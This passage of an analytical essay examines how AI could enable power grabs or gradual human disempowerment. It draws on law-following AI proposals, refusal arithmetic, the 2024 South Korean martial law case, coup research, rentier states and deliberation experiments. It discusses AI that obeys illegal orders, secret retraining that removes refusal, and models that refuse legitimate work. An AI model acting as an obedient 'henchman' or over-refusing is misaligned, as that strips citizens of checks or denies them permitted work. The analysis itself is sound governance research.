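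Voting is one answer, as long as elections still matter. Another commenter points out that "the powers that be" are not a single group. Parties, agencies and companies want different laws, and some would find an organised bloc of citizens a useful ally. This reply works quite well for power grabs, because a plotter's rivals have good reason to look for allies. It works less well for gradual disempowerment, because the rivals may all want to replace their staff with AI, even if they disagree about everything else.

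Kulveit expects AI representatives to help at the margin, but thinks people also need a state whose institutions aim to empower its citizens. He and his colleagues had earlier recommended similar delegates, on the grounds that they could argue for people's interests and still keep up with the competition that is replacing people. One reply to his post proposes that the state give each citizen an equally powerful AI and have the AIs debate under fixed rules, as in a legislature. That would deal with inequality between citizens, but the government would run everyone's representative.

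*My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* argues that even excellent advice may change nothing, and gives climate change as an example. Scientists broadly agree about the danger, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has described the consequences in detail, yet governments have not coordinated on a sufficient response. The comment also argues that a company's own AI would be unlikely ever to tell its chief executive to stop developing AI, even if that were the right thing to do.

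The climate example is a stronger objection to advice than to representatives, because a representative can move a pension or join a lawsuit without first persuading a government. But a firm that replaces its workers does resemble a polluter. It keeps the savings and spreads the political harm across everyone, and information alone doesn't change that.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's coups report, is more hopeful about leaders. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he notes that only a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If truthful AI warned them that they were all about to lose control, they would have a strong reason to make a deal, and because they would deal with one another repeatedly, each could punish the others for cheating. This argument is plausible, and it is part of why Davidson expects gradual disempowerment to leave a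 few people in power rather than nobody, but such a deal would offer the rest of the population very little.

Davidson also sketches how truthful AI could fail. People might come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers. Some companies would still sell truthful systems, but most customers would deny that these were more truthful, ignore rigorous studies showing that they were, and treat warnings from the people who used them as an attack. The tools could then work perfectly and make no difference. Researchers can test whether people seek out and use good AI advice, and some have started to.

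### What the tools would do for plotters

Forethought shares Hadshar's worry that coordination tools would also help conspirators. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede that some tools could help small cliques gain and keep power. They are especially wary of commitment tools, which let someone bind themselves in advance to a course of action. Two governments could use one to commit to a treaty, but a blackmailer could use the same tool to make a threat believable. A society might also bind itself permanently to a choice it later regretted. Private communication carries a similar risk, since the encryption that hides protest organisers from the police can also hide plotters.

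However, plotters and the public need somewhat different help. A dozen plotters can already talk to one another, but they have difficulty getting other people to comply. Members of the public who dislike what is happening often don't know how many others feel the same way, and an open, large-scale tool could help them find out. Developers who want to favour the public should therefore probably build open tools for large groups before secret commitment devices for small ones.

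Forethought's 2026 proposals for government AI also concede in a footnote that tools that help citizens coordinate won't stop a sudden takeover with advanced military technology, though they could matter a great deal if checks on power erode slowly. Hadshar explains in her interview that gaining power by shaping what people believe takes time, so control of information matters less in a sudden takeover.

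AI reasoning tools also have time to work against slow power grabs. If an elected leader takes eight years to dismantle a constitution, an informed public has that long to respond. Even a one-night coup may follow years of preparation, during which the tools could help. Once the coup begins, only the people and machines that receive the orders can still stop it.

### Refusal, delay and some arithmetic

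Governments answer to the public partly because civil servants and soldiers sometimes refuse clearly unlawful orders or carry them out slowly. Forethought cites the South Korean commanders who refused orders during the 2024 crisis. Delay takes less courage than refusal, since an official who would never openly defy a minister can still ask for the instruction in writing or wait for a legal opinion. This gives courts and journalists time to act. Large bureaucracies are slow even when everyone in them obeys, which also limits what a leader can do. Replacing officials with AI could remove all of these limits.

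Officials can also use delay to frustrate a lawful policy that voters chose, and it slows good reforms as well as bad ones. Its merit as a check on power is that it applies to everyone who holds power.

An order is more likely to be stopped if it needs the cooperation of more people who might refuse. Suppose one needs 20 officials, each with a 5% chance of refusing, and a single refusal is enough to stop it. If the officials decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If AI systems that never refuse take over 15 of the posts, that chance falls to about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵).

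Keeping all 20 people in their posts could be worse than removing three-quarters of them if the 20 are prone to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when they should have questioned it). Suppose each of them has an AI adviser that always recommends going ahead, and nine times out of ten they accept its recommendation without thinking. Each official's chance of refusing drops from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance that anyone stops the order drops to about 10%. Automation bias would also be much harder to see than staff cuts, because the organisation chart wouldn't change.

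The advisers might sometimes object. If each official had a separate adviser that objected to such an order 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of stopping the order would return to 64%. If all 20 officials used the same adviser, the chance would be only 14%, because the adviser would have one chance to object instead of 20. If the officials always followed the shared adviser's recommendation, the chance would be 5%, because all 20 signatures would reflect one judgement.

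| Who decides | Chance of a stop if one refusal is enough | Chance of a stop if it takes two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people who judge for themselves | 64% | 26% |
| 5 people and 15 AI systems that never refuse | 23% | 2% |
| 20 people who defer nine times in ten to AI that never objects | 10% | 0.4% |
| 20 people who defer nine times in ten to one shared adviser that objects 5% of the time | 14% | 5% |

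The 5% is an invented figure, so the results are not forecasts. Real officials would be more likely to refuse an order to shoot protesters than an order that merely looked irregular. They also talk to one another. If fear makes them all comply, the chance that at least one refuses is lower than 64%, but if one refusal encourages others to refuse, the order may fail completely.

The most optimistic assumption is probably that one refusal is enough, because a leader can often replace a single official who refuses. If two refusals are needed, automating 15 posts cuts the chance of stopping the leader by a factor of nearly 12, rather than about 3. The leader may also be able to choose which posts to automate, and would have reason to start with those held by the people most likely to refuse.

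The possibility of refusal matters mainly for power grabs, where at least some people would find the order objectionable. Gradual disempowerment consists largely of decisions that hardly anyone would refuse. If each official's chance of refusing were 0.1%, 20 of them would stop the decision about 2% of the time. Human posts matter in such cases because the institution still depends on the people in them. Deference to AI also erodes that dependence, though more slowly, since a strike by a ministry's officials would soon lose its force if the ministry no longer used their judgement.

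### Why required human oversight may not last

Governments could keep people in these posts by law. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be stopgaps, because they sacrifice value, which gives people a reason to evade them and gives rivals without such rules an advantage. That pressure is likely to grow as AI improves. A human reviewer improves a decision only while a person working with AI does better than AI alone. As AI gets better, the reviewer adds less and causes more delay, so the rule sacrifices more value every year.

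A requirement for human oversight is easiest to keep when AI is weak, which is also when it matters least. As AI improves, human review costs companies more in lost profit. Few bank managers will risk a fine to avoid a review that costs 1% of profits, but many will if it costs 30%.

A bank's cheapest way to evade this requirement, and possibly a legal one, is to keep its reviewers but give each of them 30 seconds per case. The bank would still have the human decision point that the law requires, but the reviewers would behave like the deferential officials in the calculation.

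The argument is much weaker against rules aimed at power grabs, because those rules can cover far fewer decisions. A country could require several people to approve any use of autonomous weapons on its own territory while letting AI handle the army's logistics. It would lose almost nothing in normal times, and a foreign rival would gain little by not having the same rule. Forethought prefers safeguards of this kind, arguing that a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. Slowing gradual disempowerment would take something closer to requiring a person in every loan, benefit claim and hiring decision, which is much more expensive.

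Human oversight can still be worth having as a stopgap. If it holds for ten years, governments can use that time to negotiate a common rule and build inspectors they trust to verify compliance. Reasoning tools and human decision points would then support each other.

Davidson questions the aim of keeping people in decisions. He points out that human decision-makers are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. He thinks that once there was strong evidence that AI was deeply aligned, keeping people in charge could be like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. In his view, handing decisions to AI might even increase people's effective control, because they would get more of what they wanted.

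This disagreement depends on what control is for. Davidson has a strong case if the purpose is only to get good results. If people also need to be able to change course later, much depends on who can give the AI new instructions and whether those people still have any reason to listen to everyone else. His argument seems right for decisions that people could reverse, but acting on it seems much riskier for those they couldn't.

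### Law-following AI as a substitute for human refusal

If AI is going to replace people in these posts anyway, developers could train it to refuse some orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents refuse illegal orders and also avoid illegal means of carrying out legal ones, so an agent told to win a contract would not hack a competitor. The article calls agents without these limits "AI henchmen" and warns that a government staffed largely by them would be much more prone to tyranny.

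O'Keefe and colleagues rely on the ability of modern AI to read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, whereas lawyers used to imagine that programmers would have to translate a few specific laws into code. An agent could look up the relevant law, keep track of changes and consult a human lawyer in hard cases. The legal duties would fall directly on the agent. This would be a big change to the legal system, though the article compares it to the invention of corporations as legal persons. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that before governments entrust agents with power, they should verify that the agents obey the law even when someone instructs them to break it. Testing would be needed to determine how reliably current models would pass such a check.

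The case is strongest in government. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, explain that the threat of later punishment only weakly restrains officials, who may have legal immunity or receive a pardon. Legal systems therefore try to prevent abuses with oaths, injunctions and several independent points at which someone can block an action. Human officials also have consciences and worry about prison, their reputations and hostile questions from Congress. An AI agent that only does what its operator intends has none of these restraints by default, though training it to follow the law would restore one.

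Training AI to follow the law has some advantages over training it to follow ethical principles. Elected legislatures make the law, and it comes from a small number of recognised sources. Courts can also settle arguments about what the law means, while no similar procedure exists for arguments about ethics.

Law-following AI would make illegal orders more likely to be stopped than in the earlier example. If the 15 automated posts all use one model that refuses 90% of illegal orders, and five people remain, the chance that the model or a person stops an illegal order is about 92%, compared with 64% for 20 human officials. However, all 15 copies would make the same decision, so anyone who secretly retrained the model to obey would lower the chance back to 23%. Protecting the model from tampering is therefore at least as important as making it good at legal reasoning.

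The chance would also be 23% for an order that was legal but that a decent official might refuse. This gap is serious because an aspiring autocrat with a compliant legislature can change the law first. A commenter on Greenblatt's post raised the same problem with personal representatives. A government could insist that the representatives put its laws ahead of their clients, which would seem reasonable, and then rewrite those laws as it pleased.

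Forethought mentions a more minimal requirement, that government AI must not help to undermine the constitutional order. This might prevent some abuses that are technically legal, but somebody would have to define "undermine", and a model that applied the definition too broadly would refuse legitimate work. Some participants at the law-following AI workshop suggested giving AI duties to the public or even to the Constitution. That might prevent more of these abuses, but it would give AI a great deal of discretion to weigh competing loyalties for itself.

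Law-following AI could also reduce human influence in ordinary government. In the workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even when they support the law, as with traffic rules. Legislators may have written some rules without intending anyone to apply them so aggressively. Strict AI would also remove the small judgements officials make on citizens' behalf, such as overlooking a late form. Developers could make the AI more lenient, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that there are probably many laws it shouldn't enforce perfectly. But somebody would have to decide how lenient to make it, and whether it should read a statute by its wording or its purpose. A few developers might then make choices that thousands of officials and judges make now.

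A legislature that would never accept robot police with unlimited obedience might accept law-following ones. The legislature would then be safer from a coup, but the state would need fewer of its citizens. Law-following AI therefore looks like a good safeguard against illegal seizures of power, but it is likely to speed up gradual disempowerment unless the law itself reserves some decisions for people.

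If AI agents can be made to follow the law, they could help protect decisions that the law reserves for people. Suppose a statute requires a judge to approve every search of a home. A law-following agent would not search without that approval, even if the police wanted to save time. This would remove one of the easiest ways to evade the rule, but the legislature could still repeal the statute, and the judge could still approve applications without reading them.

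## Historical evidence: refused orders, divided armies and states that do not need taxpayers

Keeping people at decision points helps against a power grab only if some of them refuse to carry it out. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, tested this on the night of 3 December 2024, when he declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly before its members could overrule him. Political scientists call this a self-coup, because the person grabbing power already holds office. AI had no known part in it. But courts, prosecutors and parliamentary inquiries have since questioned people at most levels of the chain of command, so it is known, with some gaps, who obeyed and who did not.

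### Who refused in Seoul

South Korea's constitution lets a majority of the Assembly, 151 of its 300 members, demand an end to martial law. Yoon's opponents had the votes, so he had to keep them out of the chamber. The Constitutional Court described his orders in the ruling that removed him from office on 4 April 2025. According to Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, he told his defence minister to send troops, called the national police chief six times, and ordered the army's Special Warfare Command to "break down the door and pull out those inside". Police sealed the Assembly grounds, and some lawmakers climbed over the fences. Other soldiers entered the election commission, where they took the duty officers' phones and photographed the computer system.

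Several people did not do as they were told. Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, names the following, among others.

| Who | Order or request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled Seoul's airspace | Let the troops' helicopters through | Refused three times because nobody would clearly state their purpose |
| Colonel Yoon Bi-na and six other military lawyers | Search and seize the election commission's servers | Objected that the search would be illegal |
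| Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, legal director of the 1st Corps | Set up a joint situation room with the police | Advised that the order was illegal, and the corps sent no troops |
| Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service | Help to arrest people on a list | Did nothing |
| Cho Ji-ho, national police chief | Send police to the Assembly, arrest lawmakers and locate people on the list | Sent the police but did not help with the rest |
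| Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command | Bring lawmakers out of the Assembly | Told troops to wait on the far side of a bridge |

The effect of the helicopter delay is the easiest to estimate. Yoon declared martial law at 22:27, the helicopters reached the Assembly at 23:40, and the lawmakers voted to end martial law at 01:02. Won puts the delay at 40 minutes. Without it, the soldiers would have landed at about 23:00, two hours before the vote. Many lawmakers had probably not yet arrived by then.

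Accounts from the officers closest to the chamber are harder to trust, because their prison sentences may depend on what they say. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who led the Special Warfare Command, testified that Yoon told him over a secure phone to drag the lawmakers out, though The Korea Times (2025) noted that the former defence minister denied it. According to Asia Business Daily's *Special Forces Commander Gwak Jong-geun Appears for Court Warrant Hearing*, Kwak also said that he consulted his field commanders and did not follow the order. But in Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*, one of those commanders, Brigadier General Lee Sang-hyun, said that Kwak rang him between 00:50 and 01:00, passed the order on and told him to cut the electricity if necessary. If Lee is right, the order reached the brigade minutes before the vote, and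 it may have failed as much because time ran out as because officers disobeyed.

Colonel Cho's case is even less settled. Many South Koreans praised him for holding his men at the bridge, and one special prosecutor concluded that he had acted passively or refused. A second special prosecutor disagreed and indicted him in August 2026. Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* gives both sides. Prosecutors argue that he sent troops towards the Assembly with batons, knowing that there was no terrorist threat, and did not promptly withdraw them when the order to remove lawmakers came. His lawyers reply that he thought the deployment was an unannounced drill and deliberately held his troops back. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* adds that he allegedly told units to leave their firearms in the vehicles, which is consistent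 with either account. An officer who only delays has much less evidence to offer a court later than one who openly refuses.

Many people obeyed their orders. In August 2026 a court sentenced the commander of the special forces unit that led the blockade on site to 12 years in prison and Brigadier General Lee to 10, according to Financial News' *Kim Hyun-tae, former 707th Special Mission Group commander, sentenced to 12 years* (2026). The police chief also received a 12-year sentence, even though he had partly refused his orders.

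### What the refusals were worth

Observers disagree about how much credit the soldiers deserve for stopping Yoon. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* describes military self-restraint as seemingly the only thing that stopped him, and The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) describes disobedience in the lower ranks as crucial. An assessment by GIGA (2025), a German research institute, concludes that the attempt failed only because opposition parties and civil society mobilised so quickly. Civilians blocked soldiers from the main hall while 190 lawmakers gathered and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon gave in about six hours after his declaration.

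The Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively. The judges who sentenced the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, to 23 years in January 2026 credited them too, along with the politicians who hurried to the Assembly, according to Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Suk-yeol's 12·3 Rebellion Was a Palace Coup*.

This combined explanation seems right. The refusals gave parliament time, which mattered only because the law allowed it to end the emergency and enough of its members were willing to climb a fence to do so. The crowd probably could not have held off troops who were ready to shoot. But not all of the troops' restraint came from conscience. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* reports that the court that convicted Yoon of insurrection noted efforts to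 limit live ammunition and physical force, and called the plan not highly sophisticated. A more ruthless plan would have been a harder test of the soldiers' willingness to refuse.

South Korea was also lucky by historical standards. In data that researchers described in Asia Times, about half of ordinary coup attempts succeed, compared with more than four in five self-coups by democratically elected leaders. Yoon was unusual in starting his self-coup without the prior support of his own party's leaders. People in key positions can stop a power grab, but they usually don't stop one led by an elected leader.

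Yoon had filled key security posts with alumni of his old high school, according to GIGA, and Georgetown Security Studies Review's *The Soldier and the Democratic State* finds that the top commanders readily accepted his orders. The clearest refusals came from an airspace controller and some staff lawyers, whom the plotters had apparently not thought to replace. This supports the earlier arithmetic, in which each additional person who might refuse improves the odds. But flight clearance and legal review are desk work that a defence ministry might automate early, simply to save time and money.

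An obedient AI controller would have cleared the helicopters at the first request, at 22:46. A law-following one might have raised the same objection as Colonel Kim, because his was procedural. It is harder to imagine a machine that obeys slowly and half-heartedly, as some soldiers did, since no army would knowingly buy one. A machine might also be easier to deceive. Georgetown Security Studies Review reports that commanders told the special forces that the situation with North Korea was serious. The soldiers then met unarmed citizens and could judge for themselves, but a machine that relied entirely on its commander's data feed might never have that chance.

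The martial law episode tests human decision points and checks and balances together, and it bears almost entirely on power grabs rather than gradual disempowerment. The checks also had to work afterwards, and not all of the armed men involved were reluctant. In January 2025, the Presidential Security Service blocked investigators who came to detain Yoon, and the investigators succeeded only on their second attempt. The Supreme Court has since finalised a seven-year sentence for that obstruction. *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026) reports that the appeal verdict on Yoon's life sentence for insurrection is due on 26 January 2027.

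### Why rival forces can stop a coup or start a war

Rulers have long kept separate guards to protect themselves from their own armies. Whether this works depends on how soldiers choose sides.

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. In Singh's theory, coups are coordination games in which officers back the side they expect the others to back. Most officers have political preferences, but they care more about avoiding a civil war and staying off the losing side, so they may join plotters they dislike. Loyalty and rebellion are both stable outcomes, and the army moves from one to the other when officers' beliefs about one another change.

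This explains why plotters rush to seize radio stations. When they confidently broadcast that the coup has won, every officer hears it and knows that the others have heard it too. Senior officers have an advantage because they can call meetings and issue orders through normal channels. In Singh's data, about two-thirds of their coup attempts succeeded, compared with less than a third of those from the lowest ranks.

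Seoul fits the theory fairly well. Yoon had television and the chain of command, but the opposition leader livestreamed his rush to the Assembly, and the unanimous vote gave every hesitating officer a public sign that Yoon was losing. AI reasoning tools could serve the same purpose by quickly verifying which broadcasts and orders were genuine. But plotters with convincing fakes could also persuade officers that the plotters were winning.

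In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin studied what happens when rulers divide their forces, a practice known as counterbalancing. She assembled data on the security forces of 110 countries from 1960 to 2010, including presidential guards, militarised police and militias outside the regular army's command. She compared countries and years statistically, then traced individual coup attempts to see what the rival forces did.

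Coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced the regular army with a separate armed force. Such a force makes it harder for plotters to coordinate, and its members have a reason to resist a coup, because a victorious army might disband them. But De Bruin did not find that rival forces deterred coup attempts. Creating a new one raised the risk of an attempt in the following year, since regular officers resent losing money and status to it and may want to strike before it is ready.

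These effects could cancel out, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of a coup attempt each year and half the attempts succeed, so the annual risk of a successful coup is 5%. If a new guard raises the chance of an attempt to 15% and lowers the success rate to a third, the risk of a successful coup that year is still 5%, but the risk of a failed one doubles from 5% to 10%. The trade-off improves in later years only if the army's anger fades while the guard remains.

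A failed coup can be worse than a successful one if it leads to civil war. De Bruin found that counterbalancing can have this effect, because the losing side has its own weapons, commanders and reasons to keep fighting. In Sudan, for example, Omar al-Bashir built up the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces partly to protect himself from his army. The paramilitaries and the army removed him together in 2019, then went to war with each other in 2023.

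De Bruin's evidence only indirectly supports proposals to split control of military AI. Most of the rival forces she studied answered to the ruler and protected the ruler from the army. The AI proposals are meant to protect a constitution, sometimes from the ruler, and a second force under the same president would not do that. Yoon's guards, for example, were a separate force, and they protected him from arrest. Control of military AI would therefore have to be split between different institutions, not just between different suppliers' machines.

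During a coup, human officers hesitate because they don't know what the others will do, and that hesitation gives the government time. Copies of a single AI model might not have this problem, since each could predict what the others would do. Robots would not resent a rival force as soldiers do, though their commanders still might. Dividing the army does not help with gradual disempowerment, because a state can split its robots among five commands without needing its citizens any more than before.

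### Do states neglect citizens they do not need?

The closest historical parallel to gradual disempowerment is the rentier state, a government that lives on income from oil or minerals instead of taxing its people's work. The economist Hossein Mahdavy popularised the idea in a 1970 study of Iran. A government that needs taxes has to bargain with taxpayers, who may demand a say in how they are governed. A government that sells oil can buy its people's acquiescence with cheap fuel and public jobs, and can pay for police if that fails. The term "intelligence curse" was chosen to echo "resource curse", on the theory that AI revenue would harm many countries in the way oil is supposed to have harmed some.

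Michael Ross tested the political part of the theory in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He found that states more dependent on oil exports tended to score lower on a ten-point democracy scale five years later, after allowing for income, their earlier scores and other differences. He estimated that oil alone would lower the score by about 1.5 points in a state as dependent on it as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995. The pattern also held outside the Middle East, and other minerals had a similar effect.

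Ross found some support for three explanations. Oil-rich governments taxed lightly and spent freely, they built up their security forces, and their people moved more slowly into the industrial and service jobs where workers tend to organise. Only the first is the bargain over taxes that the rentier theory describes. The security spending looks more like a resource for someone who is seizing power or has already seized it.

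Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the whole finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil exporters differ from other countries in many ways that a regression cannot measure, such as a colonial past or a weak state. Bad government may also cause dependence on oil by keeping the rest of the economy from growing. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself over time, in some cases with data back to 1800. They also tested whether oil producers became less democratic than similar countries without oil. They found no general link between rising resource income and dictatorship, and many of their tests pointed towards a small benefit for democracy.

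Haber and Menaldo's design deals better with lasting differences between countries, but averaging over a long period may hide a change. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross returned to the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil began to hinder transitions to democracy only after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised their oil industries and prices soared, so the money went straight to the rulers. This reconciles much of the evidence, but it calls for some caution because Andersen and Ross proposed the dividing line after seeing Haber and Menaldo's results.

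*Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), by Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes, finds that, after allowing for lasting differences between countries, oil helped dictatorships survive mainly by protecting them from rival autocrats. The likely reason is that oil money pays for a loyal army. If so, oil would do more to protect rulers from coups than to let them neglect their citizens.

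The evidence suggests that oil income helps existing autocrats keep power when the state controls the money. It gives much weaker support to the claim that matters most for gradual disempowerment, that an established democracy will stop responding to citizens once it no longer needs their taxes.

Norway is the obvious counterexample. When it struck oil in 1969, it had had parliamentary government for generations and already had a competent tax administration. It kept taxing its citizens heavily, put the state's oil income into a public fund, and later adopted a rule limiting how much of the fund the government should spend each year. Botswana was very poor when it found its large diamond deposits just after independence in 1966. It has held regular elections ever since, although one party won all of them until 2024, so wealth and an old bureaucracy are not strictly necessary for elections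 to survive resource income. Venezuela already had plenty of oil when it became a democracy in 1958. It remained one for four decades, then lost its democracy under leaders who used oil revenue to entrench themselves.

The most plausible difference is that strong limits on the government existed before the money arrived, or that leaders built them while they still needed broad support. Thad Dunning's *Crude Democracy* (2008) adds that resource money can stabilise a democracy in a very unequal country, because rich people have less reason to fear that voters will tax them. If early limits made the difference, that is a reason to set up public funds, spending rules and independent audits before AI revenue becomes large. Nationalising AI companies also looks riskier, because oil seems to have done most of its political damage once governments collected the profits themselves.

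But Norway still needed its people as nurses, engineers, soldiers and oil workers, and they could still strike. Oil income can let a state do without taxpayers, but it still needs workers, whereas sufficiently capable AI could let it do without both. Norway's success may therefore be a poor guide to a country where most people have no economic role. AI income could be easier to tax than oil income if it is spread across many competing firms, but it might just as easily go to a few companies in another country.

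### How exposure led to a surveillance law

American intelligence reform in the 1970s is a test case for transparency and for how checks and balances can use it. In December 1974, the journalist Seymour Hersh revealed in *The New York Times* that the CIA had spied on American citizens inside the United States. The next month, the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up an investigation, led by Senator Frank Church. The Church Committee interviewed some 800 people and examined about 110,000 documents.

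Its reports described decades of abuse under presidents of both parties. The CIA opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters. The National Security Agency obtained millions of telegrams through secret arrangements with three telegraph companies. The FBI at one point listed at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency, and it tried to destroy Martin Luther King Jr.'s reputation. Some of this was deliberate abuse of power against political opponents. But much of it grew from one programme to the next without anyone planning the whole, so the case also somewhat resembles gradual disempowerment.

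Exposure led to lasting institutions because Congress could act on it. Both houses created permanent intelligence committees, and in 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). To wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence, the government generally had to persuade a special court that the target was probably a foreign power or its agent. The court met in secret and normally heard only from the government.

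Hearing only the government's side proved to be a weakness of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The court approved roughly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012 and rejected 11. Those figures understate its scrutiny, because the government withdrew or rewrote some applications when judges objected, and the court later reported substantive changes to about a quarter of applications over three months in 2013. But the judges still depended on the government's honesty. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign.

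The executive could also bypass the court. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without the court orders that FISA required. In 2004, senior Justice Department officials and the director of the FBI prepared to resign over part of the programme, and Bush changed it. The public learned of the warrantless wiretapping only when *The New York Times* reported it in December 2005. Exposure again led to a law, but this one mostly accommodated the practice. In 2008, Congress legalised much broader surveillance of foreigners abroad and gave legal immunity to the telephone companies that had helped.

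In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the FISA court had secretly allowed the agency to collect records of most Americans' telephone calls. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised this, and Congress voted to end the bulk collection a few weeks later.

All three exposures depended on insiders who talked to journalists. This weakens any comparison with AI, because an agency that used AI to collect and analyse its data could run such programmes with far fewer insiders. Automatic logs might supply some of the information that insiders had, but they would help only if the people who received them were free to act on them. Senator Jay Rockefeller, for example, was one of a few members of Congress who knew about Bush's wiretapping. In 2003 he wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not properly evaluate the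 programme, because secrecy rules prevented him from consulting his staff or technical experts. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the programme continued.

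## Experiments on voters, deliberators and people who approve AI decisions

Disclosures about American surveillance led Congress to change the law, but many proposed disclosures about AI would depend on voters responding to them. Researchers can test whether voters respond by giving such information to a randomly chosen group and comparing what they do with what people who didn't receive it do. Researchers have run similar trials on AI tools that inform or persuade people, and on staff who approve a machine's recommendations.

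### Telling voters about their politicians

Metaketa I is probably the best test so far of whether facts about politicians change votes. Seven research teams designed matching field experiments and committed to an analysis before they saw any data, so that nobody could leave out a disappointing result. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports on the six that went ahead, in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. In the two months before an election, some voters received a flyer, text message or video about how their incumbent had performed compared with other politicians, while other voters received nothing. The information covered legislators' work in parliament in Benin, for example, and municipal malfeasance in Mexico.

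The teams expected good news, meaning a record better than the voter had believed, to win the incumbent votes, and bad news to lose them. Across 24,007 observations, support for the incumbent rose by 0.6 percentage points with good news and 0.4 points with bad news. Neither effect is distinguishable from zero, and turnout barely changed. The trials could reliably detect only effects of about five percentage points or more, so they may have missed smaller effects, which can decide some elections.

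Voters most likely ignored the facts because the facts did not change what they thought of a politician's honesty or effort, even when they considered the source credible. Some voters also had trouble understanding the material. Prior knowledge does not explain the result, since voters' beliefs about their politicians had almost no relation to the record (a correlation of 0.05).

The Metaketa I result weakens the case for disclosure as a remedy for gradual disempowerment. A rise in AI's share of GDP is a more remote concern for voters than a mayor's missing money, and the statistics that Kulveit and colleagues want would be useful only if enough people demanded a rule in response. The result matters less for power grabs, because Forethought would send the most sensitive information to people such as legislators and auditors, whom Metaketa I did not test.

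How people received the information may have mattered. Three of the teams also gave it out in public, so that voters knew their neighbours had heard it too. Good news then had a large effect, though bad news still did not, and most of the difference came from one of the three experiments. The result is weak support for Singh's account of coups, in which people act once they know what others know. In Benin, the information worked better when researchers explained why a legislator's work mattered and helped villages to coordinate. An older study by Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), found that corrupt Brazilian mayors lost votes when audits were published, especially where a local radio station could spread the findings. A disclosure law therefore probably needs broadcasters and somebody to explain the numbers.

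The spread of negative information would also need protection. Dunning and colleagues saw some signs that politicians tried to undermine it, most clearly in Mexico and India. The planned Indian experiment on politicians' criminality never took place because of practical problems. Someone planning a power grab would have far more to hide than these politicians did.

### AI as a mediator

If people do little with facts they receive on their own, discussing them with others might help. The Habermas Machine, an AI system from Google DeepMind, writes statements that a divided group can accept. Each member first writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to run a simulated ranked-choice election and shows the group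 the winning draft. Members criticise it, and the system repeats the drafting and ranking to produce a revised statement.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested the system on more than 5,000 people in Britain and compared its statements with those of ordinary participants assigned to mediate. The AI's lead over these amateurs was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share of participants who preferred its statements at more than 56%. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues say they think the system's speed and scale matter more, since it took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes. They also report that groups ended less divided than they began. The first statements weighted majority and minority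 opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more weight.

The operator decides how the system counts the simulated votes. Tessler and colleagues see this as a way to protect minorities, but an official could use the same setting to favour a faction, and participants would see only a reasonable-sounding statement. Nobody in the experiment had a motive to rig the result, and no government had promised to act on it. The study therefore supports using AI mediation to help with drafting, but it does not show whether the method would still work in a dispute over power.

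Critics also question whether discussion should aim at consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports the objection that Habermas never thought it should, so a machine that searches for the most agreeable wording may replace the argument people needed to have. That would matter for gradual disempowerment because a bland agreement could hide how much people disliked the direction of events.

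Human attention is a more practical limit. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that AI mediators can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. It proposes delegating the discussion to AI representatives. This could give many more people a voice, but each would do less of the thinking, which is a drawback if the aim is to keep people involved.

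### Correcting false beliefs and planting them

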